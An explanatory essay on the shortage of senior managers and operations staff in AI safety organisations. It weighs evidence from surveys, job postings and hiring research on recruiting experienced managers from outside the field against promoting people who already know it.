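# Hiring experienced managers from other industries into AI safety organisations

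## The shortage of managers in AI safety and the evidence for it

AI safety organisations try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as deliberate misuse and the loss of human control. They include research nonprofits, think tanks, public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and programmes such as MATS that train researchers for the field. Most of the nonprofits are small, and many draw staff and money from effective altruism (EA), a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources.

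Money has become easier for AI safety organisations to find. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, expected in May 2026 to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from its main partner alone. It added that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions over the next several years. Many people who run, fund or advise AI safety organisations doubt that these organisations can use such sums well, because they lack people able to lead teams and run operations. This claimed shortage is called the management bottleneck. One proposed remedy is to hire experienced professionals who learned to manage in companies, consultancies, governments or other nonprofits. These people are in mid-career or later, usually with at least five years of work experience. Whether hiring them would help depends on whether the shortage is real and which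 kinds of people are missing.

### The jobs

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit careers adviser, gives the fullest description of the posts in its July 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*.

A chief operating officer (COO) helps make an organisation's strategic decisions and then sets up the systems to carry them out, such as reporting lines, a hiring process and a pay policy. One expert compared the work to strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to carry out the advice. In a small team, the COO may also run a hiring round or an event. As the team grows, a director of operations can take over particular functions.

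A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive, to free up that leader's time. Some sit in on most of the leader's meetings and handle their email, while others take over part of the leader's portfolio. Coefficient Giving has advertised for two chiefs of staff, one in AI governance and one in biosecurity, and rated the posts at least as impactful as its grantmaking jobs.

A recruiting lead seeks candidates, designs the tests that sort them and manages hiring rounds. A programme manager designs and runs fellowships, workshops or events and tracks their results. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people want the job. A research manager plans, supports and supervises researchers' projects but doesn't necessarily set the research direction.

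People in the field use "generalists" to mean staff hired for operations, management or organisation-building rather than for research or policy expertise. The term covers both hard and soft operations, a distinction that matters for outside hiring. Hard operations is specialist support work such as finance, law and payroll, which differs little between fields. Soft operations includes programme management, talent management and similar work, where decisions depend on what hiring managers call context, meaning knowledge of AI safety's arguments, organisations, people and priorities. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, organisations can typically fill hard operations jobs from outside the field but often have to fill soft operations jobs from within it.

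### How one vacancy holds up many hires

A field can need more people even when its organisations can't take them on. Each new hire needs someone to set goals, check work and settle questions that involve several teams, and the people who have to do this are already busy.

In a comment on Coefficient Giving's May 2026 recruiting post, a team lead at the funder said they had hired four grantmakers straight from university or graduate school, and all four had moved large sums within their first eighteen months. But the team could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them. The post estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That figure comes from a job advertisement and may be too high, but even a fraction of it would be a large amount of grantmaking to lose because the team lacked a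 manager to supervise a new hire.

An unfilled operations post can also limit hiring. Unless someone runs recruitment, issues contracts and sets up systems that still work when the team doubles in size, the organisation cannot safely add researchers, even if it has people to supervise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that hiring one good head of operations might make several other hires possible.

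80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit, which it does not name, that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. If each manager there can supervise six people, the 39 staff below the chief executive need seven managers, counting the chief executive. At 80 staff, 79 people need supervision, which takes 14 managers. Seven more people must therefore start managing within the year, whether they are hired from outside or promoted. If none do, the existing seven can supervise only 42 people, so the organisation can grow only to 43 staff, making three hires instead of 40. Each additional manager raises that limit by six.

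The six is an assumption, since 80,000 Hours gives no ratio for the nonprofit. Other plausible values change the size of the problem but leave it in place:

| Reports per manager | Managers at 40 staff | Managers at 80 staff | Extra managers needed | Largest possible staff with no new managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 41 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 41 |

Growth also changes the kind of work managers do. If everyone who manages has six reports, a chief executive and one layer of managers can cover at most 43 people (1 + 6 + 36). In an organisation of 80, some managers below the chief executive have to manage other managers. They must choose and coach people who fail in different ways than they did, and notice when a team they don't manage directly is in trouble. Most people who do this in EA organisations seem to be doing it for the first time.

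Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes for the field, is growing in the same way on a smaller scale. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced $50 million of new funding later that year, and it aimed to have 18 by the end of the year. Six of the ten jobs it then advertised were senior, and five of those six were for heads of teams. One reader of the announcement warned that an organisation growing this fast can become one its leaders do not know how to steer.

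Critics of the field's hiring ask why, if supervision is the bottleneck, funders don't pay for more middle managers, onboarding and training. They point out that technology companies desperate for staff during the pandemic hired imperfect candidates and trained them. They argue that an organisation that keeps waiting for the perfect candidate may not be as short of people as it believes. The objection has some force, but training newcomers also takes up supervisors' time, which is already scarce.

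### Surveys and job advertisements

80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, published in September 2025, reports answers from 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. It lists great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context as hard to find. The public summary does not give the response rate or say how many leaders named each group. Several respondents also thought that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could get hired for roles outside technical research after a course or fellowship. This is slightly at odds with a shortage of senior people.

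Ten months later, 80,000 Hours made a stronger claim in its career review, that organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. It cited two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker. The review does not name the grantmaker or link to its survey, which does not appear to be public. That survey is very weak evidence because readers cannot check its sample or questions. The other survey is probably the one of 38 leaders, and if so, the ranking depends on answers that the public summary leaves out.

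Job advertisements are a cruder but much larger source of evidence. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. Research appeared on 43% of them, operations on 19% and management on 14%. The true share for operations may be nearer 15%, because until mid-2024 the tag also covered strategy. Among the 349 postings with a leadership title such as chief, head or director, 52% were tagged for management, 36% for operations and 9% for research.

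So employers who advertise for leaders mostly ask for managers. But the number of postings doesn't show how hard these roles are to fill, since a post that attracts a good candidate in a week counts the same as one that stays open for a year. The total also misses the many senior searches that never reach a job board, and it includes large AI companies and government bodies, whose problems may be quite different. Only 30 of the 440 postings from 53 nongovernmental organisations combined management with operations. Even allowing for private searches, these organisations may be short of dozens of senior people, or perhaps a few hundred, rather than thousands.

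*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), an anonymous tally of 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June 2026, classed 46% as explicitly senior and 6% as open to early-career applicants. The senior titles range from chief of staff to principal, a rank often held by researchers or engineers, so the 46% probably includes senior technical staff as well as managers.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, published in May 2026, is the most careful attempt to compile such evidence. It ranks operational jobs among the hardest to fill and senior operators as particularly scarce, based partly on unpublished data and five interviews with senior operations professionals. It found no systematic data that could show whether leaders and founders are also in short supply. A shortage of leaders would be hard to see from outside, because when a director leaves, a researcher may fill the post out of duty.

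According to the review, many generalist openings also seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Candidates for senior operations posts tend to be either junior people with strong mission alignment, meaning that they share the organisation's goals and its view of which risks matter most, or senior people without it. The shortage is therefore of people who have both seniority and strong mission alignment, and its severity depends on how strictly employers require both.

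These sources are less independent than their number suggests. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which lists research management and executive talent among the field's gaps, grew out of a conversation with Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, as its text acknowledges. Several of the organisations that describe the gap also run programmes to close it. Kairos has a residency for generalists, and 80,000 Hours advises people who want to change careers. They may still be right, since people who recruit all year are well placed to notice what they cannot find, but much of the apparent agreement may come from the same few observers. Some employers also do not see the problem. In 2026 a leader at one small, established research organisation did not count operations hiring among its top challenges,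 and had filled its last gap through a referral.

### The operations bottleneck of 2018

There was a similar shortage in 2018, when 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. An updated version is still available as *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, as is the 2017 survey of EA leaders on which the article drew. The leaders named the skills they most needed, both for their own organisations and for EA as a whole. Operations scored 23 across the two questions and management 33, level with generalist research. On those figures management was already the larger gap, although the article focused on operations. The explanation was much like today's. Funding had risen suddenly, and a team that grows from five people to more than 30 can no longer get by with few systems.

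The article seems to have worked. 80,000 Hours later reported, in a note added at the top, that more people in the community had taken an interest in operations and that several hiring rounds had succeeded. Employers had also found it easier to fill the jobs from outside the community, and openings had become fewer and more competitive.

By January 2022 recruiters disagreed about whether the shortage of operations staff had returned. One who hired for fully remote organisations regularly had more than a hundred applicants for an operations job and about ten highly skilled candidates in each round. Others, several of them hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area, said the need was urgent. They disagreed partly because some were thinking of junior operations staff and others of chiefs of staff and executives. After funding grew in 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours also wrote that organisations needed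 more operations people again.

The episode suggests that a call for recruits can fill junior operations jobs within a couple of years. It gives less reason to expect the same for senior jobs, which take much longer to grow into.

EA organisations found managers where they could. Many had very young staffs and first-time managers, and some promoted people who had never wanted to manage. Companies often do this with their best engineer, though in an EA organisation the person was more likely to be its best philosopher. Some of these people worked hard at managing and became good at it, while others burned out or had teams that struggled to get things done. This account comes from informal conversations with a few organisations, so it doesn't show how common these experiences were.

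### Mentors and managers

Much of the discussion conflates two kinds of senior person. The best evidence on one kind, senior researchers who can mentor junior ones, is an interview study by MATS Research. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, whose main complaint was a lack of these mentors. Each mentor can supervise only a few people well, so organisations hire only people who need almost no supervision, and promising juniors are not hired. A few larger organisations had spare capacity but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. Teichman presents the study as a synthesis of impressions, with no quantitative claims, and most of the interviews concerned technical work.

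In this case, unlike the staffing example above, the missing person is a mentor, who has to judge whether a research question is worth asking, how large a project to attempt and when to abandon it. The interviewees called this judgement research taste and thought it was perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Someone who has spent fifteen years running a logistics firm does not have it and will not acquire it in a six-month handover. But that person may be very good at setting clear goals, dealing with an underperforming employee or designing a pay scale, which are the skills the 80-person nonprofit lacks.

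A manager from industry could therefore relieve the shortage of people who run organisations, but could ease the shortage of mentors only indirectly. If a senior researcher spends a day a week on recruitment, budgets and performance reviews, a manager could take over that work, and the researcher might use some of the time to mentor. How much time this would free is unknown, and the hire would not add anyone who can judge research.

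Research managers fall between the two, and writers classify them inconsistently. The summary of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats the job as something senior researchers might do to mentor juniors, while its main text adds that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. 80,000 Hours goes further and suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, given some familiarity with AI safety research. Much depends on how an organisation divides the work. An outsider with some technical literacy looks like a reasonable candidate if a senior scientist sets the direction and the research manager keeps projects moving, but the job is closer to mentoring if the research manager also reviews papers and advises on which experiments to run. Some employers expect a strong project manager without a research background to struggle, while others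 think such a person could learn enough in weeks.

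## The case for hiring managers from outside the field

An organisation that can't find a manager who knows AI safety could hire one who doesn't and teach them the field. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, makes the case for doing this. Its author had just read 80,000 Hours' claim that a lack of senior managers was holding back AI safety organisations, and thought the remedy was obvious.

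### Recruit first, teach later

The author treats senior management as a skill in itself: delivering results on time and within budget, coaching a team, and finding and removing whatever blocks the work. Companies often approach good managers about jobs in fields the managers barely know, because they want this skill rather than specialist knowledge. Such managers are therefore used to learning a new field quickly.

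Experienced managers usually change jobs after a recruiter or someone in their network contacts them. They will sit long interviews and take work tests once they have a serious chance of the job, but they don't compete with 200 other applicants, and they don't have six weeks free for an intensive course. Many have never heard of effective altruism. An employer that advertises a post and then screens for people who have read the field's literature will rarely see them.

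The author therefore wants employers to find people with the right managerial record, interview them to check their ethics and enthusiasm for the mission, hire them, and then give them time to learn the field. The author admits that this is unfair to people who have spent years in the community and applied for hundreds of jobs, but the aim is to use the funding well. The author, who is not a senior manager, also believes that many people late in their careers would work for a nominal salary, but this is a guess and the argument doesn't depend on it.

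*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) provides some support for the point about job searches, based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, which was more than they would expect for a more senior job in another industry. One employer received 670 applications for a single opening. Most of the 18 professionals came to the study through an earlier article on the same problem, so people with a grievance are probably overrepresented. Still, an eight-month process would put off almost any well-paid manager who wasn't already looking for a job.

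In the same interviews, one organisation said that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well because they set priorities and used independent judgement. This is a reason not to trust a CV. The forum post's proposal can still work because it leaves room for work tests, but finding people with the required experience is harder than it sounds.

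According to 80,000 Hours, some employers already teach new staff on the job through reading groups, conferences and mentoring, although others say they are too busy. Hiring from outside the field looks easiest in hard operations, where employers ask for less knowledge of the field. It is much riskier for a chief of staff, who may have to stand in for the chief executive within weeks.

One interviewee suggested copying the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. People with graduate degrees in any discipline took the same national assessment, and those who passed could work for any federal agency for two paid years while both sides found out whether they suited each other. A shared scheme like this would spare small nonprofits from having to assess outsiders on their own. But the fellowship wasn't aimed at established managers, and it supplied a single employer, whereas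 separate AI safety organisations would first have to agree on what to test.

### Training built for researchers

Outsiders lack context partly because the field offers non-researchers few ways to get it. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

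Clay thinks this distorts hiring for other jobs. Someone in the top few per cent at research is unlikely to be equally good at running an organisation, but fellowships select for research and their alumni go on to fill all kinds of posts. A fellowship also serves as proof of commitment. Clay imagines two candidates for a senior management job. One trained at MATS, became a researcher and rose to research manager. The other has an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The second might have pledged 10% of their income to charity and started a local AI safety group, and many employers would still see the first as more committed. (One experienced recruiter replied that they would indeed choose the first, but because management is easier to teach than technical judgement.)

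Clay based the post on about 30 hours of research. Kairos and MATS have since opened programmes for people who aren't researchers, but more programmes like these would mostly help junior generalists. The manager in the forum post has no time for a fellowship and needs an employer willing to pay them while they learn.

Other social movements are another possible source of recruits. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* originally said there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit, train and connect others for a cause) outside the AI safety community. When a reader objected, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because no network connects them and their job titles don't include "fieldbuilding". Another commenter found this astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has chapters in every state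 and some four million members. Labour, health, religious and voter registration movements have decades of similar experience. The commenter estimated that tens of thousands of people do this work, many of them on LinkedIn, and suspected that the AI safety field hadn't looked for them.

The commenter is right about the numbers, and searching for "organising director" or "chapter coordinator" seems easy to try. How well the experience fits depends on the job. Someone who has run volunteer chapters in a dozen states could probably do the same for a group that campaigns on AI. A fieldbuilder who decides which researchers to train, or advises donors on which organisations to fund, needs to know the field's priorities, which they won't learn by working in a labour union.

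### Does management skill transfer?

The whole case depends on the assumption that people who manage well in one place will manage well in another. Research on outside hiring only partly supports this.

*Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) compared people whom an American investment bank had hired from outside with people it had promoted into similar jobs. It used records of 5,260 workers from 2003 to 2009 and controlled for rank, function, division and several other features of each job. Promoted workers got better performance ratings for the first two years, after which the outside hires caught up. The outside hires had more education and experience, and the bank paid them about 18% more at the start. They resigned at a 21% higher rate, and the bank removed them at a 61% higher rate. Those who stayed were promoted faster.

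Bidwell offers two explanations. New hires lack skills specific to the firm, and the firm knows less about them than about its own staff, so it makes more mistakes in choosing them. The outsiders improved mainly by learning. The pattern held when Bidwell followed the same individuals over time, so the departure of weaker hires doesn't fully explain it. Bidwell told workers that their skills are often "much less portable than you think they are", according to Time's *Why External Hires Get Paid More, and Perform Worse, than Internal Staff* (2012).

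The study's coefficients imply that, at the start of a job, a promoted worker's odds of a higher rating were about 2.4 times an outside hire's for meeting targets, but only about 1.4 times for competence. But the bank judged that workers had fallen short of their targets in only about 2% of cases, so a typical weaker hire met the targets without exceeding them.

It is hard to say how far this applies to a nonprofit with 20 staff. The bank's outside hires had probably done similar work elsewhere, since Bidwell learned in interviews that the bank expected relevant experience. A manager who moves from logistics to AI safety must learn a new field as well as a new employer, so the gap could be wider. But the bank had a large staff to choose from, and the people it promoted usually did more senior versions of the same work. Those who were promoted and moved to another part of the bank in the same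 year did little better than outside hires, and a researcher who becomes head of operations makes at least as big a change. A small nonprofit may also have nobody to promote, in which case the alternative to an outside hire is a reluctant researcher or an unfilled post.

One result weakens the case for copying corporate headhunting, because workers hired through employment agencies and search firms got lower ratings than those who were referred by employees or applied unprompted. Referred workers also cost less. This is a reason to ask staff, board members and funders which good managers they have worked with, although in AI safety many of the people they suggest will come from the same community.

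Bidwell found the same pattern of higher pay and lower ratings at a second investment bank and a publishing company. *Build or Buy?*, a study by Philip DeOrtentiis and colleagues with a sample of 3,697 from a quick-service retail business, also found that internally hired managers performed better and started on lower salaries. Outlets with internally hired managers did better on service, which the researchers treated as specific to the organisation, but no better on financial results. The gap in service narrowed over time but did not disappear. If AI safety organisations resemble this business at all, outsiders should do relatively well in finance and other hard operations, and take longer to become good at soft operations.

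Studies of chief executives are more favourable to outsiders. HealthExec's *External candidates may make more effective hospital CEOs* describes research on 490 hospitals that changed their chief executive. The 408 that hired from outside suffered a one-time fall in relative efficiency but later made larger productivity gains than those that promoted insiders. However, these outsiders may already have worked in health care. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is an Outsider CEO a Good Choice?* covers 140 changes of chief executive at American airlines and chemical companies between 1972 and 2002. Outsiders did better than insiders when the industry was growing fast or the company had been doing badly, but performance usually suffered when they rushed to change strategy. AI safety is growing fast, but the finding about rushed changes suggests hiring outsiders to run the organisation and keeping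 them away from its research priorities for the first year.

Even previous experience of the top job may matter less than the forum post assumes. Stewart's (2016) work on nonprofit executive turnover cites research linking executive experience to better outcomes after a change of leader, but also research favouring organisations with an heir apparent. Harvard Business Review's *Why Rookie CEOs Outperform* (2021) reports researchers' view that experience may help less in very uncertain times, when leaders face unfamiliar problems. Nonprofit Quarterly warns boards not to assume that a candidate with a business background will make a better chief executive than someone who knows the field. None of these sources covers AI safety organisations, and the studies of banks and large companies are a poor guide to a team of 12.

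### Automation and short timelines

80,000 Hours expects AI to increase the need for experienced managers. In January 2026 it wrote that, as organisations delegate more work to AI, they will rely more on people who can oversee its output, teach others to use it and coordinate teams of humans and AI systems.

The best evidence that skill at leading people carries over to leading AI agents comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six human teams and six teams of AI agents. Each leader had three followers and a puzzle to solve, such as diagnosing a faulty machine. The clues were scattered across the team, so the leader had to question the followers and combine what they knew. Leaders who did well with people also did well with AI, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction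 for measurement error. The correlation was still 0.69 after controlling for hard skills such as logical reasoning and typing speed. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions.

This supports part of 80,000 Hours' argument. But Weidmann and colleagues measured leadership skill, not years of management, and found that age did not predict it. The task in their study was to extract information, whereas a manager who oversees AI often has to notice that polished work is wrong, which takes knowledge of the subject. A former finance director can spot a bad budget whether a person or a model wrote it, but can't tell whether an AI-written safety evaluation tested the right thing.

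Automation could also reduce how many managers organisations need. If AI lets 40 people do the work of 80, a nonprofit that planned to double its staff no longer needs twice as many managers. AI may also take over some of managers' own work, such as scheduling, reporting and much of recruitment. 80,000 Hours could still be right that each remaining manager matters more, but that would support hiring fewer, better managers.

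Many people in the field think very powerful AI may be only a few years away. This seems to favour managers who can already do the job over juniors who need a decade to grow into it, but it also leaves less time to teach an outsider the field. Whether hiring an outsider is the better choice depends on how long the employer would otherwise wait to fill the role.

Suppose an outsider does 60% of a fully informed manager's work in the first year, 80% in the second and all of it after that. The percentages are invented, though the two-year lag matches Bidwell's. Over two years or more, the outsider loses 0.6 of a year's work compared with an informed manager who starts on the same day. Hiring the outsider is better if the search for the informed manager would take more than about seven months. If only one year of useful work remains, the outsider loses 0.4 of a year's work, and the break-even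 search time falls to about five months.

Short timelines make an empty post more harmful, but they don't strengthen the case for an outsider over a good insider who can start immediately. The calculation also leaves out the time colleagues spend teaching the new manager and the damage that manager could do while still learning. That damage is probably small for a payroll system, but for a decision about which research to fund or publish, it could easily outweigh seven months of waiting.

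## The case for putting knowledge of AI safety first

Some AI safety organisations would rather leave a senior post empty than risk the wrong hire, according to people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*. This caution is reasonable even in a field that takes large risks with its grants, because senior managers often act without review. A chief of staff may answer a funder on the chief executive's behalf within the hour, while a researcher's draft is usually reviewed before anyone acts on it. If the chief of staff has misunderstood what the organisation is trying to do, the chief executive may not find out for months.

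### What senior staff need to know

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior staff who already know the field. The most important is that senior staff set priorities and sometimes stand in for the leaders, so they have to understand why the organisation makes its decisions. Some leaders believe humanity could go extinct within ten years because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Others think the main beneficiaries of their work could be digital minds that don't exist yet. People with such beliefs spend money and time in ways that would look odd at an ordinary charity or start-up. Organisations with more familiar concerns, such as the misuse of AI, are often so small that a senior manager has to help with strategy anyway.

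Shared beliefs also hold a small team together. 80,000 Hours compares joining an AI safety team to joining a political party or a climate nonprofit, where people work better and are happier if they believe in the cause. A manager who privately finds the mission far-fetched will struggle to persuade others to work hard for it.

The third reason is that knowledge of AI safety takes a long time to teach. Much of it is unwritten, and the people who could pass it on are busy. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because if staff are too busy to train a manager, the organisation probably needs one badly.

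How much context a manager needs also varies between employers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, covers many research areas and has less of a house view.

### A budget that depends on a forecast

Suppose a nonprofit's leaders think there is a 25% chance each year that transformative AI will arrive and end the period in which their work can help. A dollar spent this year then counts in full, one spent next year counts for 75 cents, and one spent in the fifth year counts for about 32 cents.

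A capable finance director from a hospital charity might spread $10 million evenly over five years. If there is a 25% chance each year that any money not yet spent will come too late to help, the expected value of that plan is about $6.1 million. Spending $5 million in each of the first two years would raise it to $8.75 million, so the faster plan is better unless rushing wastes more than about 30% of the money. If the yearly chance is only 5%, the two plans are worth $9.05 million and $9.75 million, and the faster one is better only if rushing wastes less than about 7%. An organisation that doubles its spending could easily waste that much.

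These numbers are invented, but they show how a competent outsider could go wrong without making an accounting mistake. The finance director has assumed that the next five years will be much like the last five, which is sensible at a hospital charity.

The chief executive could easily correct this error by telling the finance director to plan on 25%. It is harder to correct the many smaller decisions that nobody thinks to discuss, such as whether to sign a five-year lease or spend six months choosing a payroll system. Still, an insider who understands the forecast but has never managed cash could do worse by hiring 30 people and having no money to pay them in the third year.

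One leader involved in hiring senior operations staff gave real examples of decisions that need context: whether to recruit junior or senior researchers, whom the research is for, and whether to encourage weekend work. In this leader's experience, people without the context often hold strong opinions about them that make little sense to someone who knows more. The leader would be wary of hiring anyone who wanted a large say in strategy but couldn't accept being overruled.

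Someone else pointed out that deciding whether a team should work weekends takes two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of what the organisation is trying to achieve, which determines how much strain to accept for the sake of speed. The other is knowledge of what weekend work does to a team after a year. People learn that by watching it happen, and an experienced outsider is more likely to have seen it. One person doesn't need both kinds of knowledge, as long as the people who have them will listen to each other.

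### Why some jobs need less context

The split between hard and soft operations follows from this. A payroll manager succeeds if staff get the right pay on the right day, whether at an AI safety organisation or a law firm. The manager of a research fellowship must decide which mentors to invite, which applicants to accept and what to do about a project that is making no progress. Each decision depends on a view of what the field needs. Employers filling the second kind of post therefore care less about professional expertise than about whether candidates can spot an unusually good opportunity that an outsider would miss.

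People who run AI safety training programmes often see only zero to five qualified candidates among the hundreds who apply for a generalist job. The demand for context on AI safety helps explain this, because very few outsiders can meet it, however well they manage.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with AI safety, while larger organisations have many jobs, such as those in finance, that don't. In a team of six, for example, the person who pays the invoices may also choose the speakers for a workshop.

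Some experienced managers think employers apply the soft category too broadly. They argue that someone managing the development of a training course can hire an expert to write the content, while they themselves handle the timetable, staffing, budget and quality. This is a good argument about producing a course, but it is less convincing for a fellowship, where most of the work is choosing the people.

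Gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, expects context about AI safety to matter less in operations, communications, information security and some empirical technical research, and more in fieldbuilding, broad strategy research, fundraising from the field's own donors, and middle and upper management. This weakens the case for outside hiring, because the chief operating officers and chiefs of staff whom organisations most want are in the second group.

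### How long context takes to learn

Much of the dispute is about whether a good manager needs weeks or years to learn the field. The most direct evidence comes from eight interviews with AI safety organisations in 2026. The interviewers approached about 20 organisations and got seven conversations, including a follow-up with someone they had already interviewed, and one written reply. Most of the organisations did fieldbuilding or governance. Both interviewers were trying to move into generalist work in AI safety, so they had a reason to notice barriers to entry.

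Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most generalist jobs, whereas professional judgement and outside relationships take years to build. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The participant with the most direct experience of hiring considered previous work at a nonprofit the best sign of a good candidate for operations jobs.

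The participants disagreed about what to screen for. Some put mission alignment first, because they thought they could teach context but not commitment. Others put professional competence first and argued that anyone who accepts the field's salaries and uncertain careers has already shown some commitment. Neither group put prior knowledge first. The interviewers suspected that hiring managers often mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment, which would explain why candidates who care a great deal about AI risk fail at the first stage.

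If newcomers can learn the context in weeks, employers have little reason to demand it before they hire. But Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy and was speaking personally, warned in a comment on Gergo's post that senior jobs can require much longer. A venture capitalist who wants to become a grantmaker may need to know the weaknesses of competing theories of change (accounts of how a project's work is supposed to achieve its goal) and who else might fund each project. A critic of the eight interviews also doubted that weeks are enough, unless the newcomer gets far more individual mentoring than organisations usually provide.

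These estimates may refer to different levels of knowledge. After a month of reading, a good manager can probably follow a strategy meeting but may still be a poor choice to lead one. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to reach either level.

The same critic, who had run a small regional group and admitted to having little management experience, also raised the problem of promotion. An employer can hire an outsider and severely limit that person's chances of promotion, or insist from the start on someone who shares its values and understands strategy. The first option may suit an accountant who is happy to remain an accountant. It works badly for a head of operations, who may be next in line when the director leaves, and an ambitious manager is likely to turn down a job with such limited prospects. The critic added that another organisation might later hire the outsider into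 an unsuitable role, but that seems a smaller worry, since the second employer can make its own checks. The limit on promotion is a real problem, but only for outsiders who never learn the strategy.

### Promoting people who already know the field

Many organisations fill management roles by training junior staff and promoting them. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, has said that great junior operations staff can "eat their boss's job". One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders, for instance by drawing up a budget for a world in which AI advances quickly.

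A grantmaker quoted anonymously in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* made a similar case for hiring young people. They argued that moving a senior AI safety expert into grantmaking takes that person away from other valuable work, and that experienced people from outside don't always do well. Value alignment and initiative don't depend on age, so in their view it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. The grantmaker, who had entered the job early in their own career, also thought that experience of political advocacy was worth less than people suppose, because results come so slowly that advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. If that is true, however, insiders have had little chance to test their judgement against results either.

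According to Gergo, hiring managers also prefer people who already know AI safety because they expect to have to argue with an experienced newcomer about which risks matter most, and they expect older people to be harder to persuade. In the comments, Geoffrey Miller called this ageism and said he had encountered it often in EA. Patrick Gruban of Successif, who had just turned 50, said he had not encountered it and had found people receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs. But he thought that organisations unaware of their own biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders.

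Promotion also puts inexperienced people in charge of others. In December 2022 a commenter on *Some notes on common challenges building EA orgs* argued that among talented managers, those with experience will always outperform those without it, and that moderate incompetence was normal at many EA organisations. In very young organisations, managers have to work out every procedure from scratch while teaching new staff how to hold down a job. One participant in the eight interviews described operations run by people who thought like researchers, whose work others had to correct. Another joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to piece together the history.

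Promoting managers from within is riskier when an organisation grows fast. With six reports per manager, a nonprofit that plans to double to 80 staff would have to promote seven of the 33 people who don't yet manage anyone, and half its managers would then be in their first year. Promotion looks much safer for an organisation that adds one manager a year.

It also makes an organisation more insular. If the 25% in the budget example is wrong, colleagues who learned it from the same reading are unlikely to notice. A newcomer who asks where the number came from might be useful for that reason alone, if the leaders are willing to be questioned.

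### Proving judgement from outside

80,000 Hours describes senior hiring as a chicken-and-egg problem. Recruiters want candidates who have shown good strategic judgement in AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to practise or display it. Recruiters therefore rely on referrals and people they meet at conferences, which busy professionals find hard to attend.

Organisations often fill senior roles through personal connections. Conor Barnes, commenting on Gergo's post, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. This is one person's guess, but it fits the eight interviews, in which four participants named personal connections as the most common hiring channel and all but one of the others implied it. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, and applicants' use of AI has made written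 answers a poor guide to how they think. Organisations also fear having to dismiss someone, partly because funders may take it as a sign of bad management. So they choose people they already know, and these usually don't include a manager who has spent 20 years in another industry.

Gergo, who had talked to dozens of such professionals at EA conferences, describes one who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and couldn't see why. Soon afterwards, the applicant went to a conference and told Gergo, "Oh, I get it now."

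Gergo lists many things that people from outside the field lack, including knowledge of the main risks and of what each organisation does about them, familiarity with many books, the names of prominent people, the history of the movement, and terms such as "crux" and "updating". Knowledge of the risks clearly affects a manager's decisions, but much of the rest mainly helps a person to sound like a member of the movement. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group, replied that he wanted candidates to take AI risk and fairly short timelines seriously but didn't mind whether they knew a phrase like "takeoff speed". He thought he might be in a minority.

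*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test values but in practice tested whether candidates attended events, took part in programmes and knew the vocabulary. Employers can check jargon quickly, but candidates can also learn it quickly, so it is poor evidence of judgement. Employers can misread outside experience too. A public health specialist commenting on the same study had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI work, although public health staff often have to act on new problems with little information.

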